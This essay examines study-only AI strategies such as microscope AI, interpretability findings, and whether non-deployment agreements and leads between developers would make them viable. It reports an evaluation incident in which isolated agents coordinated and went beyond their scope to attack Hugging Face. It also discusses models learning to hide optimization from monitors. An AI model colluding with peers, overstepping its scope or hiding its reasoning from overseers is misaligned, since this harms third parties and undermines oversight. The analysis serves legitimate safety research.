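# Study-only AI strategies and agreements not to deploy frontier models

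## What it means to train AI models only to study them

A study-only strategy is a plan to train advanced AI models solely to extract knowledge from them. Developers would examine what a model had learned and leave all action to people who had read the findings. They would not sell access to the model, let it write software or give it any other job. The strategy's appeal is safety, because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal, and a model that isn't allowed to act has fewer ways to do harm.

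A developer that trains a model only to study it gives up whatever the model could have earned or achieved if deployed, meaning used for any purpose other than study. A rival that deploys its own models does not give this up, so a study-only strategy may not succeed unless rivals also hold back.

### What a trained model contains

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of parameters or more, and training sets their values. To train a language model, a program feeds the network a passage of text, compares the probabilities it assigns to the next word with the word that actually follows, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this over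 an enormous quantity of text. Engineers don't write the rules of grammar into the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, quotes a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

Inference means running a trained model. The parameters stay fixed while the model processes a new input. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, until the last layer produces an output. Studying a model also requires inference, because researchers must give it inputs to see which activations they produce.

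A model may contain knowledge that nobody has written down, because training tends to store any regularity in the data that improves the output, whether or not a person has noticed it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Yet in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from its activations. If self-play led AlphaZero to concepts that people already had, it may also have led to concepts that people lack.

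Researchers try to extract such ideas through interpretability, the set of methods for finding out what a trained model has learned and how it computes its outputs. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features, or patterns of activation that correspond to a recognizable concept, in one medium-sized commercial model. He thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more. Some newer work is more hopeful. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons (the basic units of a network) in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata also worked on a companion study at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In that study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues find that they can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.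 Even if these claims hold up, a catalog of neurons would only be a starting point for learning what a model knows about a subject such as chemistry.

### Microscope AI

The best-known study-only proposal is microscope AI. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), an account of the opinions of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The account is Hubinger's interpretation, and he warns that Olah may not hold exactly these views. A year later Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, restated the idea in two steps:

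1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, while using interpretability tools to verify that the model performs no optimization.
2. Use the same tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

Optimization here means searching among options for the one that scores best by some objective. Training a predictor might produce such a search inside it, with an objective its developers never chose, and the resulting system might deceive them. Most other proposals try to ensure that any objective inside the model is a good one. Under microscope AI, developers would instead halt if they detected any optimization at all.

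Hubinger sees two difficulties with this check. First, modeling and optimizing may not be clearly separable, since a world model that can identify the best action for an agent in a given situation probably has to run some kind of search to do so. Second, even if they are separable, a model might start to optimize, and learn to hide it, before the tools detect it. The scheme therefore depends on interpretability for its safety as much as for its usefulness.

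Olah explains how a microscope differs from a tool with the example of Google Translate. People use Google Translate as a tool, entering a sentence to get a translation. AI safety writers use the terms "tool AI" and "oracle AI" for systems like this, which supply useful information and leave the acting to others. A microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate, which a linguist could use to study how two languages correspond without requesting a translation. By this standard, a chatbot that only answers scientific questions is an oracle, because its users receive conclusions without seeing the knowledge behind them. A deceptive model could slant those conclusions.

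### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Few experiments have extracted knowledge from inside a model and taught it to people. The most complete is a chess study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not know, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

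They represented a concept as a vector, a list of numbers that picks out a direction among the activations of one layer. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one from the same search. They then solved for the vector *v* that would

minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

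where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the better and the worse continuation. The constraint makes the concept at least as present along the better line as along the worse one. (For concepts that consist in avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.) Minimizing ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, pushes most entries to zero and so strips out what the concept does not need.

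This produced many vectors of little interest, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another machine. The students were earlier versions of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. The researchers trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested for novelty and kept only vectors that patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

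The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles built on three or four concepts each. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts tested, the players improved on eight, scored the same on three and scored worse on two.

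In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, lets Black chase it off by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king slightly exposed, so White can give up the queen a few moves later and have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

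Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The sample is tiny, and a "correct" answer means the move that AlphaZero chose. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who trained on random positions, so some of the gain may come from players learning to expect strange moves. The researchers inspected AlphaZero's activations to choose which positions to show, but the lesson itself consisted of AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs, so the experiment is not a pure microscope. AlphaZero would also fail the no-optimization check, because it searches for winning moves.

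The researchers could not put the concepts fully into words, and this may be a general problem. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examined a different chess model of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. According to Hubinger's 2019 account, Olah had similarly guessed that models' concepts would become clearer as the models approached human ability and turn alien beyond it.

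### A candidate signal for Alzheimer's disease

A case from biology comes closer to the two-step recipe, because its model is a predictor. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) is about Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help regulate genes. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, with data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. To learn how the detection worked, Goodfire broke the model's last layer down into features and traced which of them drove the diagnosis. Nine features mostly determined the diagnosis, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, not fragment length.

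Goodfire then built a simple statistical formula from 11 measurements of fragment length and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, was 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. A formula based on methylation alone scored 0.55. Anyone can apply such a formula without running the original model, which is what a study-only developer would hope for. But with only 25 people, the 95% intervals are wide (0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation), so it is not clear that fragment length is the better signal. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease.

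That last worry applies to every use of a model as a microscope. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that interpretability explains the model, not the world, and cites two models of single-cell biology, Geneformer and scGPT. Researchers who studied their internal circuits found information about which genes tend to be active together, but not about which genes control others. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026), however, reports extracting from the same scGPT model a competitive, reusable algorithm that captures how blood cells develop. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) sensibly treats whatever is found inside a model as a hypothesis to test with new data and, where possible, without the model. A study-only developer would therefore still have to follow inspection with ordinary scientific work, which would take as long as it usually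 does.

### Training and performance competitiveness

The question of whether a study-only developer could keep pace with others has two parts, which Hubinger's 2020 overview calls training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. The first is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the proposed way of producing advanced AI without losing that lead. The second is whether the resulting system would do the things people want advanced AI for.

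Microscope AI looks fairly good on training. Developers already know how to train strong predictors, but not how much it costs to extract what the predictors have learned. Hubinger calls performance "perhaps the biggest question mark", because microscope AI produces only human understanding, and every action still has to go through a person. That rules out tasks that need fine motor control and the huge number of small decisions for which hiring a person costs too much. Hubinger is more optimistic about work that consists of a few weighty decisions, such as running a company or doing AI research, because a human decision-maker adds little to the cost and customers may even pay extra for one. AI research seems a doubtful example, since much of it is routine coding and running experiments, and a deployed model saves labor on both.

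According to Hubinger's 2019 account, Olah himself agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. He put more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release.

### The prisoner's dilemma

If deploying a model brings a developer money and influence that studying it does not, two developers might both deploy even though each would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table below ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the lab's ranking first in each pair and its rival's second.

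| | Rival only studies | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab only studies** | 3, 3: both learn, and neither falls behind | 1, 4: the lab falls behind |
| **Lab deploys** | 4, 1: the rival falls behind | 2, 2: neither gains on the other, and both run the risks of deployment |

If the rival only studies its models, the lab does better by deploying (4 instead of 3). If the rival deploys, the lab still does better by deploying (2 instead of 1). The rival faces the same choice, so both deploy and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 by only studying. A promise not to deploy does not help by itself, because each side still gains by breaking it. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for deploying.

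The ranking is an assumption, and small changes to it matter a great deal. If both developers thought deployment so dangerous that they preferred joint study even to deploying alone, the 3s and 4s would swap. Each developer would then hold back if it was confident enough that the other would too. This version, called a stag hunt, is much easier to solve.

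## The argument that study-only work needs others not to deploy

The prisoner's dilemma explains why a lab might refuse to hold back alone, but not what would go wrong if it did. "Study-only work needs an agreement" can mean any of three things:

- Without an agreement, a study-only lab cannot survive. Its models earn nothing, so sooner or later it cannot pay to train new ones.
- Without an agreement, a study-only lab cannot lower the world's risk, because other developers' models stay as dangerous as before.
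- Without an agreement, a study-only lab cannot match the benefits that its rivals get from deployed AI.

Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a startup studies a model for two years and then gives away two discoveries: a way to detect deception in AI models, which its rivals adopt, and a drug worth as much as anything their products have achieved. The startup has lowered the risk and matched the benefits, but it goes bankrupt because it has nothing to sell. If it had a permanent government grant and discovered only the drug, it would survive and match the benefits, but its rivals' models would be no safer. If it had the grant and discovered only the detection method, it would survive and lower the risk, but it wouldn't match the benefits of its rivals' products.

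An agreement not to deploy would close the gap in benefits between the lab and its rivals only by taking away the rivals' products, because the lab would produce no more than before.

Developers who discuss the problem tend to combine the arguments about survival and risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace (a point about risk) and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research (a point about survival). The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit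 to following them unilaterally". The research organization GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says the company's main justification is a collective action problem, since the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. The reasoning should apply even more strongly to a study-only lab, because a lab that only pauses can keep selling its older models.

### The argument in four premises

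The claim about risk matters most here, since safety is the reason for studying models without deploying them. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Study produces usable results later than deployment does.
2. The danger from advanced AI comes from whoever deploys it.
3. One developer's restraint does not change what its rivals do.
4. No developer that only studies its models has time to finish before its rivals deploy something dangerous.

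Therefore, unless others also refrain from deploying, a study-only lab does not lower the world's risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. People often ask him why developers don't use AI only for some safe purpose, and he replies that one company's caution will not prevent another from destroying the world six months later. He applies the same reasoning to interpretability. If Google DeepMind could see that a model was planning to kill everyone and refused to run it, a less careful company would still run its own model two years later.

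Even if all four premises are true, they show only that rivals must not deploy, which could happen without an agreement. A law might stop them, or a bad enough accident might scare them out of deploying. The premise about finishing first depends on how long a lead lasts, and the other three raise separate problems.

### Whether study is slower than deployment

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger argues for microscope AI on the grounds that a few weighty decisions may need only better-informed humans. For the many small tasks that microscope AI can't do, he suggests it might give people the knowledge to build other systems safely. That may be right, but the delay would remain, since somebody would have to build those systems after the study was over.

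The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen makes the best-known opposing case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents will be more intelligent than tool AIs and will outcompete them economically.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time that a process takes, then however fast the machines become, the whole process can speed up by a factor of at most

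1 / *h*.

In Gwern's example, human oversight causes half of a trading program's delay, so improving the program can never make the process more than twice as fast. The limit is tighter for a microscope than for a tool, because people have to work out what the model knows before they can act on it. If that takes 80% of the time, no improvement in the model can make the process more than 1.25 times as fast.

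People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which humans and chess programs play as teams. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of their human members' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. This counts against Hubinger's hope that keeping a human in charge of big decisions will do little harm to results. Chess is a favorable case for machines, though, because, unlike running a company, it has fixed rules and every game ends in a clear result.

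Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they learn better. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next. In one simple learning problem that Gwern cites, a learner that picks its own examples can reach an error rate of ε with on the order of log(1/ε) examples, instead of 1/ε. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 5 examples instead of about 100, leaving aside constant factors. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, but it needed self-play to go from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern also points out that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

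This second argument is about training, so a study-only lab can still train an agent in a simulation and then only study it. But such a model, like AlphaZero, would fail microscope AI's no-optimization check. If Gwern is right, the lab has to choose between weaker models and models it has more reason to distrust.

The market has gone the way Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that labs are trying to make their models agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

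Amdahl's law implies that a rival that deploys gains little speed over a study-only lab on tasks where something other than AI takes up most of the time. Both have to wait for clinical trials, for example. So a study-only lab is probably much slower than a deploying rival at writing software, but only a little slower at finding new drugs.

A study-only lab could also automate the study. *Mechanist* (2026) introduces an AI system that autonomously investigates the inner workings of other models, using a library of 32 analysis methods. People only define the question and evaluate the outcome. People would do less of the work this way, but the lab would be using one AI system to study another, giving up part of its restraint to work faster.

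### Whether study yields anything new

The AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a harsher criticism in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that microscopes will not deliver useful knowledge at all. If a fact is already on the internet, a researcher can look it up instead of extracting it from a model. If it is not, finding it may require experiments or exploration, which take an agent. That leaves patterns that are implicit in the training data but that nobody has written down. Segerie accepts that training could pick these up, but he doubts that people could read them out of the network. He also suspects that a model able to find deep truths without exploring would have to be more capable than one that explores, and perhaps too dangerous to train.

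Segerie's evidence was that interpretability had taught people almost nothing about the world. The researchers who looked inside AlphaZero had found only concepts that chess players already knew. Go players did learn from Go programs, but by watching the programs play. He wrote that nobody would learn category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) by reverse-engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao. Segerie said he was quite uncertain about microscope AI, but on balance he did not find it promising.

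In a comment on Segerie's post, Richard Ngo objected to judging new research this way, since big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, gave a more specific answer that September in a public debate with Segerie, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. He argued that GPT-3 must contain algorithms that people have yet to discover, because nobody knew how to write a program that could hold a conversation. He also expects these algorithms to be fairly simple. A polynomial with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3 has, could fit the same training text but would fail on any new sentence, because it would only have memorized the data. GPT-3 works on new sentences, so its parameters must implement something with a much shorter description. Segerie replied that some skills, such as chess endgames,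 may be only memorized cases, but Bushnaq thought that stored facts would be the easy part to understand.

Bushnaq's argument shows that a shorter description exists, but not that it is short enough for a person to learn. Even Olah, who is optimistic about reverse-engineering networks, expected the result to be gigantic. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he compared it to the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. In 2023, Bushnaq agreed that interpretability had basically no practical use.

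Results since then have weakened Segerie's case. Schut and colleagues found chess concepts that were new to grandmasters, although the grandmasters learned them from AlphaZero's moves, much as Segerie would have predicted. Goodfire's finding about DNA fragment length, if it holds up, is a pattern in the data that nobody had written down, which is the kind of thing Segerie thought too hard to extract.

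*Glyph* (2026) applies the approach to hospital data. The researchers extracted concepts from a model's internal representations and looked for ones associated with future disease. They tested a written interpretation of each concept, and counted the concept as interpretable if the interpretation could discriminate between examples with at least 75% accuracy. Among concepts drawn from radiology reports, 88.6% passed. At two other sites, 76.6% and 86.7% of the interpretations held up. The researchers had expected a high rate because radiology reports describe clinical findings in plain words. For the same reason, the concepts are unlikely to be new to radiologists, so any discovery would be in their links to later disease.

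AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that more than a decade of effort has produced little of practical use, perhaps because neural networks resemble the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing every molecule. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Critiques of Interpretability* likewise finds that the tools rarely give insights that industry can act on. It seems that interpretability tools can find new facts, but the known examples are narrow and come from specialized models.

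If Segerie is right, the case for an agreement is weaker, because study would never produce results, rather than just producing them late. It would then not be worthwhile however much rivals held back.

### Whether the danger comes only from those who deploy

If danger comes from deployment, a lab that does not deploy removes its own share of the risk. Suppose five developers deploy, and each independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one of the five only studies its models while the other four still deploy, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Strictly, then, the argument's conclusion should be that a lone study-only lab lowers the risk only a little.

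But the lab that holds back is likely to be the most careful of the five. If its chance of causing a catastrophe was only 2%, its withdrawal lowers the total risk from 36% to 34%. If its absence also makes the other four slightly more reckless, so that each now has an 11% chance, the total rises to 37%. This is a simplified version of Anthropic's argument. The numbers are invented, but they show that whether holding back reduces the total risk can depend on small effects that nobody knows how to measure.

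Study can itself be dangerous. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the recorded reasoning of one agent, which noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it improved security.

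OpenAI was testing these agents rather than selling their services. A microscope in Olah's sense has no tasks or tools, so the incident is not evidence against microscopes. But it does count against the broader idea that a lab is safe as long as it only studies its models, because studying how agents behave requires letting them act somewhere.

### Whether one lab can change what others do

Olah hoped to change other developers by changing what machine learning researchers value, without a treaty. Most of them made progress by trial and error, and he wanted them to improve models by understanding why they work. He compared the field to people who have only ever built bridges by piling up wood. Such people don't worry that nobody has analyzed the structure, but they would once they had seen a proper analysis. Olah also founded *Distill*, a journal that gave researchers academic credit for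 explaining models and not just for setting records. He hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already study complicated networks they did not design. He also thought interpretability would attract researchers who lacked the compute to train the largest models.

Olah, who doubted that microscopes could compete, offered this only as a possibility. Even if what researchers admire did change, the executives who decide what to release would not have to go along with it.

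Anthropic's history comes closest to testing this argument. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. The company survived this period of restraint, but the period was short, and other developers' progress seems to have helped end it.

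Anthropic later hoped that its scaling policy would have more influence. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company had expected such policies to become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation. For example, if a model became able to support the production of bioweapons from start to finish, Anthropic would adopt its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. The 2026 version still lists setting an example as a way to influence the industry, but Anthropic no longer promises to follow its wider recommendations on its own. This is some evidence that companies do not follow an example of restraint when it requires a large sacrifice, and few forms of restraint require a larger one than giving up all income from one's models.

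A lab could still influence how its rivals deploy, even if it can't stop them. Amodei draws this distinction when he writes of AI progress that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." A study-only lab could try to steer its rivals by publishing what it learns. Olah most favors using interpretability to audit models before release. If an audit found something dangerous, developers could discard the model and start again. He also suggests using interpretability during training, to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. Companies that would never agree to stop deploying might be happy to adopt such methods, since they lose customers when their models are faulty. The lab would then have lowered the world's risk without any agreement. This is the weakest point in the argument, which relies on the assumption that rivals' deployment is equally dangerous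 whatever the lab discovers.

The usual reply is that the same insight makes rivals' models more capable. Olah accepts that it probably does. He thinks the main question is whether people who understand models can design better ones than an automated search can. If they can, interpretability speeds up progress but also shifts the field toward designs that people understand, and he expects that benefit to outweigh the harm of faster progress. Otherwise, interpretability does neither but is still useful for audits.

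Segerie is more pessimistic. He expects developers to find it easier to use an insight to improve capability than safety, because capability is easier to measure. He cites work on induction heads, small circuits that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Understanding them has already led to better model designs. Engineers have also made models run faster with a technique that closely resembles the logit lens, a way to read a model's provisional answer from its middle layers. *Mechanist* describes a single system that uncovered unrecognized risks in models used in scientific laboratories and also improved models' capabilities. In the debate with Segerie, Bushnaq refused to explain how he would reverse-engineer a network because he considered the details hazardous.

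A lab must publish such findings to make its rivals' models safer, but doing so may also speed those rivals up. If all labs agreed not to deploy, the lab could publish with less fear that a rival would turn the findings into a more powerful product.

### What study would add to an agreement

A skeptic might accept this argument and still question the value of study, since an enforced agreement strict enough to protect study-only labs from competition would already remove much of the danger. Segerie comes close to this objection when he writes that there is a level of coordination "above which we don't die" and no such threshold for interpretability.

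The best answer is that restraint has to end somehow, and study could give grounds for ending it. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky argues that if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only gain time, because chips and algorithms keep improving and weaker and weaker actors become able to build dangerous systems, unless progress in both stops completely everywhere. Segerie proposes waiting a couple of decades and then reconsidering, which raises the question of what people would know by then that they don't know now.

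According to Anthropic, if AI safety turns out to be solvable, research could show which methods work. If it isn't solvable, the company sees its role as gathering evidence that no method can prevent disaster, so that the world's institutions can stop the development of dangerous AI. It expects that only research on large models can provide this evidence, because many of the worst problems may not appear in small ones. On this view, a halt would be safer than a study-only agreement in the short run, but would leave people with less evidence when deciding whether to lift it.

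Study alone may not supply these grounds. Yudkowsky expects many problems to arise only when a system is intelligent enough to deceive its developers or overpower them, and finding nothing wrong with a weaker model would be little evidence against such problems. He also notes that finding a murderous plan in one model does not show how to build a stronger model without one. Even many reassuring results cannot prove that deployment is safe, so findings of danger may be more useful, since one can be enough to justify continued restraint.

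A study-only agreement would also give developers a reason to report that their models were safe, since a favorable finding would let them start selling them. GovAI reports a similar problem with Anthropic's earlier policy, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the declaration would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. The people judging the evidence would therefore need to be independent of those who stood to profit from a favorable finding.

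### What full compliance would leave unsolved

Even if every developer joined and complied, people would go without whatever only deployed models can provide. The physical tasks and small routine decisions that microscope AI cannot handle make up a large part of the economy. An agreement spreads this loss evenly among developers, which keeps them competitive with each other but doesn't help would-be users. The loss also grows as the undeployed models improve.

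People can do harm with knowledge they take from a model. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that even an oracle AI that works exactly as intended could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, which the operator might not use for the common good. Microscope AI has the same problem, because the power comes from the knowledge, however people obtain it.

Hubinger raises a related worry that a proposal to train AI only on science, engineering and mathematics might produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build, without helping anyone make it safe. A microscope used only for chemistry or chip design could do the same. Segerie fears success at the most ambitious kind of interpretability for a similar reason. If researchers could rewrite GPT-4 as a readable program, they could also optimize it piece by piece, and perhaps set off a process in which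 AI improves itself.

Accidents could also still happen, since studying a model involves running it. MIRI's essay suggests that a system far more intelligent than people might be able to manipulate them merely through outputs they look at. In microscope AI as Segerie defines it, researchers would run the model only halfway through its layers, which would reduce this risk because they would see activations but never an answer. That would not help with agents that act during training or testing, as OpenAI's did. An agreement that forbids only deployment would leave developers free to train such agents and make them more capable each year.

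## How long a lead would let one actor study alone

A study-only developer doesn't need its rivals' cooperation if it finishes its research before they deploy something dangerous. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger suggests that if interpretability tools were really good and the largest AI coalition had a strong lead over the next largest, the coalition might be able to stick with microscopes "for quite some time". That might be long enough to work out how to make agents safe, or to gain a decisive strategic advantage in some other way. He does not quantify the lead or the time.

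### From lead to catch-up time

The economist Gan (2026) shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* why a developer six months ahead can usually stop for more than six months before a follower catches up. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already discovered (diffusion). Diffusion is fastest when the follower is far behind, because there is more to copy. Once the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to close the rest of the gap mostly through its own research.

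Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*).

Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the solution is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*) e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀ / *a*.

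The number *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 4, diffusion contributes four times as much as the follower's own research.

To compare catch-up time with the lead, Gan assumes that the follower had been keeping pace, always the same distance behind. It was then moving at speed *a* + *δG*₀, so the lead was *G*₀ / (*a* + *δG*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves an expression in *u* alone:

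*T*\* / lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

This ratio is 1 when the follower copies nothing, and it rises without limit as *u* grows.

If the lead is six months and the follower needs 12 months to catch up, the ratio is 2 and *u* is about 3.9. Diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress and closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. In the first six months after the leader stops, the follower covers ground that would have taken it 4.1 months at its old pace. It needs another six months to cover the remaining 1.9 months' worth.

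Gan took these inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The group wrote the post in about a week and calls its proposals tentative. The 80% is therefore inferred from two rough estimates. Nobody has measured it, and it is sensitive to the size of the lead. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

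### Why a leader that keeps training gets less time

The formula applies to a leader that stops advancing. A study-only developer might not stop, since the strategy allows it to train more capable models as long as it only studies them. Suppose it finishes a model today and studies it while training successors at full speed. If the follower can still copy from the successors, it keeps its old pace and reaches the level of today's model after six months instead of 12. If the leader trains successors at half speed, the follower takes about seven months by the same equations. Continuing to train preserves the lead but leaves less time to study each model before a rival can deploy its equal.

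Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts part of this point. He thinks a leading company has more power to pull others toward responsible practices, but also writes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

Even when compute keeps growing and AI speeds up AI research, as in the full version of Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that puts about 0.9% of its compute into capability research. But such a leader ends up with almost no margin, so it has no time to respond if something goes wrong.

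Much depends on how far a study-only developer can cut off diffusion. By selling nothing, it prevents distillation, because rivals cannot train on outputs they never see. A company that merely stops improving its products does not have this advantage. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. With no diffusion at all, the follower in the worked example would need almost 30 months to reach the level of today's model, whether or not the leader kept training. (Growing compute would shorten this.)

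Keeping secrets that well would be difficult. The AI Futures Project thinks American AI companies are far from secure against theft by a state. Secrecy would also prevent the actor from making rivals' models safer by publishing what it learns.

### How large the leads are now

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. It finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The table below applies Gan's formula to leads of four, seven and 14 months, for followers that rely on diffusion to different degrees.

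| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | *u* | Catch-up time, 4-month lead | Catch-up time, 7-month lead | Catch-up time, 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 1 | 5.5 months | 9.7 months | 19.4 months |
| 80% | 4 | 8.0 months | 14.1 months | 28.2 months |
| 90% | 9 | 10.2 months | 17.9 months | 35.8 months |

With the average lead and 80% diffusion, American developers as a group could stop for about 14 months. But the range is wide, and a government would have to decide whether to stop without knowing which row or column applied.

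The American lead looks much smaller on other measures. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by only 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reported that it was around 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

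These percentages are hard to turn into time. Two models can both score near the top of a test even if one is a year behind on harder work. Developers can also tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares closed models with open ones, which anyone can download and which include the best Chinese models. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI puts the lag of open models at four months since January 2026.

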